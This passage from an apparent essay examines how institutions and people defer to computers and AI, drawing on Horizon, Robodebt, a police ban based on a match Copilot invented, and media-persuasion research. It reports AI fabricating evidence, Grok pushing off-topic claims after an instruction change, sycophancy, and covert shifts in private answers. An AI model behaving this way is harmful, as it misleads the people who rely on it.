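These cases suggest that how hard advice is to check predicts experts' responses better than the AI's ability does. But there are few cases, the problems differ in difficulty, and mathematicians have a long tradition of withholding judgement until they see a proof. The AI's ability is still relevant. The least experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often, which is consistent with their judging the AI's ability against their own. The best test would be to give the same experts advice of equal quality while varying how long it takes to verify, but no study appears to have done this.

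When people can easily check a machine's answers, they can come to agree with it more often while deferring to it less. Mathematicians now accept some of the most difficult AI results almost immediately, but they would reject the next one just as fast if it failed a check, whatever the system's record. If an AI system's mistakes take months to show, it can mislead experts without being as far ahead of them as KataGo is. The chatbot's answer about the crack in the stairwell is, like a mammogram reading, harder to check than a theorem, because the wall might stand for years even if the answer is wrong.

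## Cases where institutions treated a computer as right

Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches of the British Post Office, had counted the cash themselves and could often tell that the computer was wrong. Many said so, but courts still convicted hundreds of them. Australians who received false debt notices under the Robodebt scheme also objected in large numbers. Both cases are relevant to step 4, the loss of public dissent, because people did dispute the computer's answer and an institution overruled them. Neither system used AI or had a reputation for intelligence.

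### How Horizon's errors became convictions

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Horizon recorded every sale and payment and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster. It prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

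Some of the shortfalls that Horizon reported were not real. At one branch in 2015, it recorded one £8,000 cash transfer four times, making the branch appear £24,000 short.

When sub-postmasters rang the Post Office's helpline about its Horizon accounting software, staff often told them that nobody else was having trouble. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and in 2007 the High Court found no evidence that Horizon was at fault. Castleton, who couldn't afford a lawyer, had to pay £321,000 in costs and went bankrupt. Seema Misra's defence team repeatedly asked for Horizon data before her trial in 2010. The Post Office's legal department received a report on a Horizon bug days before the trial, but the defence never saw it, and Misra went to prison while pregnant. Afterwards, a Post Office lawyer told colleagues he hoped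 the case would discourage other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

English law made these defences harder. Prosecutors must prove guilt, but since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Before that, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's output to show that the computer had been operating properly, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. Parliament repealed section 69 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales. The Post Office had also lobbied for the repeal. The barrister Paul Marshall argues that the commission wrongly believed that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them.

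In theory, a defendant only needed some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution then had to prove that Horizon had worked. But that evidence was in error logs and bug reports held by the Post Office and Fujitsu. The Post Office didn't disclose faults that it knew about and sub-postmasters couldn't see. The court therefore presumed that Horizon's figures were right, which left theft or incompetence as the only explanations for the loss.

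The old rule, section 69, gave less protection than it appears to. In 1993 the House of Lords held that a store detective's evidence was enough to show that a shop's tills had been working. The Post Office also prosecuted people in the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force, based on evidence from Capture, an earlier accounting program. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said in February 2026 that June Tooby represented herself in court and explained why Capture was wrong, but the judge "dismissed her completely out of hand". The debate is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026).

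The Post Office won more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, almost one a week. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, which probably includes cases brought by other bodies. The benefits department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters, and in July 2026 it was still slow to review those cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

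The errors came to light because sub-postmasters found one another. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* recounts that the magazine published seven of their stories in May 2009 and that an action group formed that autumn. The Post Office hired the forensic investigators Second Sight but sacked them in 2015. When 555 people sued, it spent more than £100 million fighting them. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon had been unreliable, and the judge compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and a special Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in May 2024.

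In July 2025 the public inquiry found that senior people at the Post Office had known about bugs in the Horizon computer system but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025). The inquiry also found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides.

### The presumption in 2026

The Ministry of Justice began consulting on the presumption in January 2025. It warned in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. The ministry also blamed the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and said a new rule couldn't stop people misleading a court. This is true, but a prosecutor who has to show that a system works must give the defence something to examine, and the ministry accepted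 that a change could help defendants in this way.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), one option is for courts to keep presuming that devices accurately capture things like text messages and photographs, but to treat evidence generated by software, including AI, differently. Horizon's account balances would count as software-generated evidence.

In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption, then withdrew her amendment. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's impression that the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, wanted to deal with the problem through court rules instead. He said that, according to a letter from the minister, France, Germany and India all require more proof that digital evidence is reliable, and he added that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt.

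The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the court rules, included computer evidence in its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026), but the item was about hearsay and existing conditions for admitting evidence. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which the committee made in June and most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the hearsay rules. The presumption therefore appears to be unchanged since the scandal.

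The United States may take a different route. A proposed federal rule would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The committee behind the proposal reviewed it in May, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026).

### Robodebt's averaging rule

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, pays some benefits every fortnight, and recipients report what they earned in that fortnight. Under Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016, an automated system compared these reports with people's annual income from tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

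Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Their A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight they were out of work. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, and people who move on and off benefits often have irregular earnings.

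Centrelink staff had previously used legal powers to get pay records from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients instead had to disprove the alleged debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to a 2021 Federal Court judgment.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging had no basis in law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year omitted the warning. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the method was unlawful, and the department that had asked for the advice never had it finalised.

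Some recipients did win their appeals. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. Similarly, a chatbot can accept a correction from one user and then repeat the mistake to the next. The Royal Commission also found that a minister had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

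Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the method was unlawful.

### A football match that never happened

In the autumn of 2025 West Midlands Police advised a Birmingham City Council safety group on whether to admit supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, to a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The police report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United, and the supporters were banned. Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* reported that the West Ham match never happened.

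The source of the mistake came out because MPs on the Home Affairs Committee questioned the police about it. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told them that the force didn't use AI and blamed "one individual doing one Google search", according to The Spectator's Steerpike column. In January 2026 he corrected himself in a letter to the committee. Microsoft's Copilot, a generative AI tool, had invented the match. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reported that the admission followed weeks of denials.

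In February, Harris (2026) reported in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* that the committee had found more false claims from Copilot. By then Guildford had lost his job. The force suspended the tool, according to the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026). In August, the police watchdog wrote to MPs about its investigation of officers, staff and the former chief constable.

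Copilot's reputation probably had little to do with the ban. The council group received a police report, and nothing suggests it knew a chatbot had supplied part of the evidence. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found that the police had overstated the threat from Maccabi's supporters, according to a Commons debate on Westminster Brief. The invented match supported a case the force was already making, so its officers had little reason to check it.

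### Why the objections failed

In all three cases, the people harmed by the mistake had less power than the institution that made it. But the errors lasted for very different lengths of time, probably in part because different parties held the evidence of the error in each case.

| Case | Evidence that would have exposed the error | Who had it | Time until a ruling or admission |
|---|---|---|---|
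| Horizon | Error logs and bug reports | The Post Office and Fujitsu | Almost 20 years |
| Robodebt | Old payslips and internal legal advice | Recipients had some payslips, and the government had the advice | More than 3 years |
| West Midlands Police | Lists of past football matches | Anyone | About 3 months |

Three cases are too few to prove this, and the Maccabi supporters also had powerful allies. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, publicly opposed the ban as soon as he heard of it, but few politicians spoke up for the first sub-postmasters. Some sub-postmasters also kept quiet out of shame.

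The institutions also had their own reasons to defend the computer. If Horizon was unreliable, the convictions the Post Office had already won were unsafe, so each conviction made it more damaging to accept the next objection. Robodebt was supposed to save the government a great deal of money. Officials could have behaved as they did without thinking either system was intelligent.

The Post Office helpline may have done as much damage as the presumption, because it told callers that nobody else had a problem. This kept them from learning how many others had objected. As with the 101 residents, the number of objections could have shown that something was wrong.

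Horizon and Robodebt show that step 4 can happen without the first three. Many sub-postmasters didn't defer to Horizon, but they lost because judges and juries, who had no direct knowledge of the branch accounts, heard that the system was robust. Some people objected throughout, and they eventually won.

### If the computer is usually right

One could reply that these systems were bad, and that institutions would have a better excuse for overruling people if the computer were nearly always right. Governments have defended the presumption that computers work correctly partly on practical grounds. A minister told the Lords in 2024 that almost all criminal cases involve some computer evidence, and that changing the burden of proof could therefore cause long delays.

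Overall accuracy is the wrong figure for a court to use, because prosecutors choose accounts that show a loss, and these include most of the system's harmful mistakes. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce one set of accounts a month and the system gets 99.99 per cent of them right. That still leaves about 14 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest sub-postmasters cause another 14, half of the people under suspicion are innocent.

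The reply gets stronger as the system improves. With one error in a million, there would be one false shortfall about every seven years, and 99 per cent of the people under suspicion would be guilty. A court that always believed the computer would rarely be wrong. But an innocent sub-postmaster would be even worse off than Castleton or Misra, because there would be no group of fellow victims to find and the judge would have good statistical grounds for disbelief. A better system therefore makes it more reasonable, on average, to believe the computer over the person, but it also makes access to the evidence more important for the few people who are right.

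The police may soon use AI to search for that evidence. In July 2026 the government announced plans for AI to sort and summarise material that might have to go to the defence, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. An average fraud case has more than 4 million documents, so AI may well find things an overworked officer would miss. But if it missed the only report describing a bug, the defendant would probably never know the report existed.

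### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Companies must design high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess eligibility for benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

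Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. A law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). So nobody can yet say whether Article 14 reduces overreliance in practice.

It probably wouldn't have covered Horizon or Robodebt even if it had been in force where they operated. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which fairly describes Horizon's accounting program and Robodebt's division by 26. It also concentrates on overseers who trust the machine too much. People at the Post Office knew about the bugs, and training them about automation bias wouldn't have made them tell the defence.

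Rights for the people affected are more useful in such cases. Under Article 86 of the Act, someone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, goes further for decisions based solely on automated processing by letting people contest them and ask for a human to intervene. Because these GDPR rights cover only solely automated decisions, institutions have a reason to add an official who approves whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

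An explanation of the averaging would have been enough to expose Robodebt, since anyone who had been out of work for half the year could see what was wrong with it. An explanation of Horizon would have helped sub-postmasters much less, because the Post Office could have truthfully said that it added up the day's transactions, and the bug in the code would have stayed hidden.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also warned that oversight can make a bad system look legitimate. Expertise doesn't seem to fully prevent failures of oversight, since the doctors also accepted wrong suggestions from AI.

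Appeals have worked better, but mainly for the people who bring them. Robodebt continued for more than two years after Carney first ruled against it. The tribunal didn't publish his decisions, so other people whose debts were calculated by averaging their income couldn't cite them.

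## How the authority of AI compares with that of mass media

Some sub-postmasters learnt only from a trade magazine that others were also having trouble with Horizon. Newspapers and broadcasters can encourage people to speak up by showing them that others share their problems, but they can also keep people quiet by making them feel outnumbered. Researchers have studied this influence since the 1940s, and some of the mechanisms they found also apply to chatbots.

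### What a trusted name adds

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources, to measure how much a source's reputation matters. One article, on whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine, was attributed either to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the atomic bomb, or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. About 94 per cent of the students considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1 per cent for Pravda.

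Across four topics, the credible sources won over a net 23.0 per cent of readers and the dubious ones 6.6 per cent. Students learnt about the same number of facts from both, so the source's name affected only what they accepted. But the main analysis covered only 61 students, and the effect varied by topic. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist changed slightly more minds than Fortune magazine.

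The experiment had no neutral source for comparison, so the gap could mean that trusted names helped or that distrusted names hurt. Hovland and Weiss thought distrust was the main cause. If so, a reputation for extraordinary intelligence might add little to a source that people already consider reliable.

Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. The credible sources' net effect had fallen to about 12 per cent and the dubious sources' had risen to about 14 per cent, presumably because students no longer connected the content with its source. This delayed rise is called the sleeper effect. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, failed to reproduce it in seven attempts with 656 people, but did find that credible sources lost influence over time if people were unprepared to argue back. Later experiments reproduced the sleeper effect, mainly when people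 learnt who the source was after reading the message.

A chatbot's authority might fade more slowly than that of mass media. In 1953, Kelman and Hovland found that reminding people of a message's source restored much of its original effect, and someone who consults the same chatbot every day is reminded of the source each time. *'Sleeper effect' accounts for durability of weak messages from credible sources*, from the University of Illinois, reports that a weak argument from a credible source can become more influential over time. For example, a resident might remember that a chatbot called a crack in the stairwell cosmetic but forget how poor its reasons were.

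### Status through attention

In 1948 the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton described another way media create authority, which they called status conferral. Press and radio coverage makes people, organisations and causes seem important. Audiences assume that important people get coverage, so they conclude that anyone who gets coverage must be important.

An AI system gains status when newspapers report that it has solved a famous mathematical problem, even among readers who couldn't follow the proof. A chatbot can also confer status on others. If someone asks for a good local surveyor and the chatbot names three firms, those firms gain status that a fourth, equally good firm doesn't.

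According to an opinion article in Fair Observer, governments, education systems and the media are the three main creators of authoritative voices, and even the voices people trust often disagree. A public that gets its news, schooling and official information through one chatbot might hear less of that disagreement.

### How people fall silent

The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann published her theory of the spiral of silence in 1974. Montgomery College's *Spiral of Silence* explains that people speak more confidently when they notice that others share their opinion, and become more reserved when they notice that others don't. According to the theory, they look to the media and the people around them for signs of which side is winning. Those who feel outnumbered keep quiet to avoid isolation, even if they haven't changed their minds and don't trust the media. Their silence makes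 their opinion look rarer than it is, so others who share it fall silent too.

The average effect is small. In 1997 Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan combined 17 studies and found a correlation of about 0.05 between feeling supported and being willing to speak. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10, which was no weaker online than offline. But the correlation reached 0.34 when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues they experience directly.

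Suppose 40 of 100 residents doubt the chatbot's answer about the stairwell and the other 60 accept it. If about half of all residents speak at the meeting, a correlation of 0.10 means that roughly 45 per cent of the doubters speak, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Doubters then make up 35 per cent of the speakers. With a correlation of 0.34, the rates are about 33 and 67 per cent, and doubters make up only a quarter of the speakers. The higher correlation probably fits this case better, because the residents are neighbours and the crack is in their own building.

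Silence is hard to study because it leaves no record, so *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) surveyed members of communities on the discussion site Reddit about opinions they might never have posted. Language models suggested controversial topics for the communities, and active members confirmed which ones were acceptable to discuss. Among members who felt they were in the minority, about 72 per cent stayed silent. This group was half as likely to post as members who felt they were in the majority.

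People seem to fear particular kinds of punishment for disagreeing. *What Do We Fear?* reports an experiment in which participants were more willing to express a minority opinion in person than online, partly because they expected more personal attacks online. A chatbot can't shun anyone, so if AI makes people fall silent, it will most likely be because they expect other people to ridicule them for contradicting it.

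People might stop challenging an AI even if they don't believe it. In 2015 Haifeng Huang reported that Chinese students with more exposure to state propaganda weren't more satisfied with the government, but they considered it stronger and were less willing to take part in political dissent.

### What television has changed

Fox News, a conservative American channel, launched in October 1996, and by the 2000 presidential election only some towns had it on cable. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared more than 9,000 towns and reported in 2007 that the channel's arrival had raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The effect was small, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

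People watch TV channels with low numbers more often, and in 2017 Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used this pattern to study how Fox News affects voting. They estimated that when a lower channel number led people to watch Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points.

*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes an experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on 763 people who watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week. Of these, 92 per cent identified as Republicans (CJR, 2022). Broockman and Kalla paid a random 40 per cent of the participants $15 an hour to watch CNN, a rival channel, and used quizzes to check that they had done so. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks before the 2020 election.

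According to Yale Alumni Magazine, those viewers were 7 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to support postal voting and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. They didn't change their party identification, and their attitudes to race, climate change and policing stayed mostly the same. Two months after the experiment, most had returned to Fox, and the changes had largely faded.

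The viewers learnt from CNN, but Lempinen reports that they did not view it more favourably afterwards, although they did view Fox less favourably. In terms of the four-step argument, a source can therefore influence people without first gaining general credibility.

Broockman and Kalla attribute much of partisan media's power to what the channels leave out. Fox told its viewers almost nothing about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than in other countries, so viewers couldn't hold anyone responsible for the difference. A chatbot user can ask about something the chatbot left out, but only if they know or suspect it's missing.

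### How hard people are to persuade

In his 2020 book Not Born Yesterday, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are more stubborn than gullible. They compare a new claim with what they already believe, and if the two conflict, they want a good argument or a source they have reason to trust. Mass persuasion usually offers neither, so it mostly fails when it goes against people's beliefs.

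Studies of campaigns and propaganda support him. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Maja Adena and colleagues reported in 2015 that Nazi radio propaganda worked best in parts of Germany with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak.

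This is good evidence against the idea that a clever enough message can make anybody believe anything. But it applies less to questions on which people have no firm belief, such as the film details in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. Few people have strong prior beliefs about a drug dose or the load on a lintel, and they most often need an adviser on questions like these.

Most of the evidence that mass persuasion fails also comes from one-way messages. Mercier himself argues that people reason best in conversation, where they can raise objections and hear the answers. A chatbot can respond to a person's particular objection in a way that a television advertisement can't, so this evidence is only partly reassuring about AI.

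Lazarsfeld and Merton argued in 1948 that propaganda could work if it had no opposition, built on attitudes people already held, or had support from personal contact. Campaigners used to need local volunteers or discussion groups for personal contact, whereas a chatbot provides the conversation itself. A sycophantic chatbot also builds on what its users already think. Whether a chatbot faces any opposition depends on how many other sources people use.

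In 2023 Mercier, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown, partly because more false content is already available than people want. This argument is strong for fake articles that nobody asked for, but it applies less well to AI advisers, because people seek out their answers.

### AI advisers and broadcasters compared

Compared with a broadcaster, an AI adviser makes public dissent easier in some ways and harder in others:

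| Feature | Broadcaster | AI adviser | Likely effect of AI on dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | People receive the same message and know that others do too | People receive separate answers in private | Easier to avoid feeling outnumbered, but harder to rebut the message publicly |
| Objections | Viewers can't question the broadcast | Users can question every answer | Easier if users test the reasons, but harder if they accept every reply |
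| Suppliers | Often several national and local outlets | A few companies supply most of the leading systems | Harder |
| Authorship | Viewers can usually see who is speaking | Answers often have no identifiable author | Harder |
| Rivals | Loyal viewers tend to avoid them | Users can put the same question to another system | Easier if users do so |
| Control | Owners or governments choose the content | They can also change private answers without announcing it | Harder |

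A shared message can have more influence than a private one. In a field experiment in a Mexican village, Eric Arias had some people hear a radio soap opera about violence against women on their own and others hear it in public. He reported in 2019 that it changed attitudes only when people heard it publicly and so knew that others had heard it too. The resident who asks a chatbot about a crack doesn't know what the neighbours have asked or been told. A private answer should therefore make that resident feel less outnumbered than an evening news bulletin would.

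But privacy also makes a chatbot's answers harder to oppose, because outside critics can't quote millions of private conversations the way they can quote a television programme to people who saw it. If everyone assumes that everyone else has asked the same chatbot and received the same answer, that answer may put as much pressure on doubters as a broadcast would. Posting a chatbot's verdict in a public thread, as users of Grok do, has a similar effect.

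Users can also find it hard to notice that an AI system has influenced them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports on a study in Science Advances in which an AI writing tool's suggestions nudged people's views even when they ignored the suggestions. Few people realised this, so most could not discount the source as Pravda's readers at Yale could.

Rival sources help only if people use them. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media have power partly because their audiences don't want to watch the alternatives. Yuyu Chen and David Yang reported a similar finding in 2019, after giving students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news, but with some temporary encouragement they did, and the changes in their knowledge and attitudes lasted.

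AI users can get a second opinion more easily than Fox viewers can, because asking another chatbot takes only a few seconds. The second answer could often differ from the first, since Grok and Perplexity agreed on only about half of the posts that both had checked. But people who choose a chatbot for its politics may be no more interested in one with different politics than Fox viewers were in CNN.

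The owners of media outlets and AI systems can use them to promote their own views. Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain reported in 2019 that local television stations bought by the Sinclair Broadcast Group covered more national and less local politics, and that their coverage moved to the right. A single change to an AI system's instructions can affect its answers everywhere at once. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed within hours because the replies were public and obviously off topic. A slight change of emphasis in private answers about tax policy would be much harder to notice.

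Governments can influence what chatbots say. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Viewers of state television usually know whose view they are hearing, but a chatbot that gives good advice about cooking and contracts may seem independent when it discusses politics.

### Help in questioning experts

AI might also make people more willing to challenge authority. Lionel Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, argues that experts have "intellectual market power", meaning they can gain attention and influence partly because their audience can't judge their claims. Companies similarly have market power when customers can't easily compare their products with competitors'. Page expects AI to reduce experts' advantage by giving everybody a knowledgeable assistant that can explain jargon and assess claims regardless of an expert's title.

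His example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19 in 2020. Raoult's first study didn't randomly assign patients to the treatment, and its final analysis excluded several treated patients who had poor outcomes. His second study had 80 patients and no control group. Few members of the public could have found these faults, and Raoult often answered critics by pointing to his status. When Page recently asked ChatGPT about the drug, it gave him a clear answer in plain English.

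This advantage makes it easier for people to challenge human experts. A resident who doesn't trust a surveyor's report can ask a chatbot which measurements are missing and then ask the surveyor about them. The resident doesn't have to trust the chatbot, because they can check whether the surveyor took those measurements.

But the Raoult example is easier than most. By 2026 other scientists had run large trials, and the journal had retracted Raoult's first paper. In March 2020 a chatbot could have pointed out the weak design, but it couldn't have cited the results of unfinished trials. Page's argument works best against a lone expert who disagrees with well-established evidence, and less well when most experts are wrong, because chatbots are trained on what experts write.

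People could also transfer their deference from the expert to the machine. If someone rejects Raoult only because ChatGPT does, "the AI says" has replaced "I am the expert" as the appeal to authority. People already argue this way in online disputes. Page accepts as fair the related objection that chatbots tend to lean left on political questions. A conservative who knows this may not trust a chatbot's criticism of a conservative expert, even when the criticism is correct.

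### Trust in surveys and reliance in practice

In 2025, Gallup, the Pew Research Center, the Reuters Institute at Oxford, and a team from the University of Melbourne and KPMG published surveys on trust in news, trust in AI, or the use of chatbots for news.

| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2025 | About 1,000 US adults | How much they trust mass media to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly" | 28% said a great deal or a fair amount |
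| Reuters Institute, early 2025 | Nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets | Whether they can trust "most news most of the time" | 40% agreed |
| Reuters Institute, early 2025 | The same people | Whether they had used an AI chatbot for news in the past week | 7% had, and 15% of those under 25 |
| Pew, August 2025 | 5,153 US adults | How often they get news from AI chatbots | 9% said often or sometimes, and 75% said never |
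| Melbourne and KPMG, November 2024 to January 2025 | More than 48,000 people in 47 countries | How willing they are to trust AI systems | 46% were willing |

The higher figure for AI, 46 per cent against 40 for news, doesn't show that people trust AI more. The Reuters Institute asked about trust in most news, while the Melbourne team asked about willingness to trust AI systems, which could include anything from a chatbot to a medical scanner. The samples also came from different countries. But the surveys show that most people were not yet getting news from chatbots in 2025, so any authority chatbots had then came mainly from other uses.

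People often rely on AI more than their stated trust would suggest. In the Melbourne survey, 66 per cent of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. People do the same with news. Yariv Tsfati and Joseph Cappella found in the early 2000s that many people who distrusted mainstream news watched it anyway.

One reason is that survey respondents judge whether a source is good enough in general, while people with a question have to choose between the sources available to them, like the residents who found a surveyor too expensive. Dino Osmanagić, who runs an AI community for young people in Austria, predicts in an essay for Imagining the Digital Future's *Epistemic Vigilance* that most people will neither embrace AI nor resist it, and that convenience will increase while trust lags behind.

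People also misjudge their own behaviour. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey in six countries, about a third of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked through to the sources. In records of actual searches, people did so only about 1 per cent of the time. The samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. People also tend to think that media influence others more than themselves, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison called the third-person effect in 1983. Asking people whether AI has changed their views is therefore a poor way to measure its influence.

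People can also rely on AI less than their stated trust suggests. For example, the people who rated a chatbot above human advisers donated no more money after talking to it. Surveys of trust are therefore more useful for tracking AI's reputation than for measuring how much people defer to it.

### Whether an AI's opinion silences people

No published experiment appears to test directly whether an AI's stated view makes people less willing to disagree with it in public. The closest studies measure whether people conform to machines, adopt the machines' wording, or talk to their own opponents.

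In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time, but much less often when they wrote their answers privately. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes conflicting results from experiments that replaced the actors with robots. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity to the robots, while Salomons and colleagues found that people did conform. The robots in these experiments acted as equals, whereas the popular worry is about a single adviser that seems far superior.

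People may conform because they think the others are probably right or because they want to avoid the social consequences of standing out, as *More Isn't Always Better* explains. Only the second reason makes people stay silent while they still privately disagree, and the evidence that machines can create this kind of pressure is mixed.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports a study in which people and AI agents communicated in pairs over 40 rounds to work towards a shared description. People were less willing to adopt contributions from partners they believed to be AI. This difference shrank when agents made up a large share of the group, which might mean that people find it easier to resist one AI agent than many.

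An AI that disagrees with people can also make them more willing to talk to their opponents. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 people chat with bots that opposed their most polarised political views. People whose bots listened actively and responded receptively were then more willing to talk to others with opposing views than people whose bots were less receptive. This is some evidence against the idea that a capable AI that disagrees with people must silence them, although talking to an opponent isn't the same as contradicting an authority that everyone else accepts.

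Simulations with AI agents can't replace evidence about people. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* that groups of AI agents could reproduce the spiral of silence, in which majority opinion dominates, if they had assigned personas and could see earlier opinions. They note that the usual psychological explanation doesn't directly apply to language models, so the result isn't evidence that people would fall silent for the same reason.

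A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether people keep quiet when they disagree with an AI system. Participants would write down their opinion privately, and then one set would see an opposing view from an AI system, a second would see one from a human expert, and a third would see none. All of them would then state their opinion in front of a group. The researchers would measure what share of the people who still privately disagreed with the view didn't say so. To detect a drop from 55 to 45 per cent in the share who speak up, which is the size of the average spiral of silence effect, they would need about 390 private dissenters in each set.
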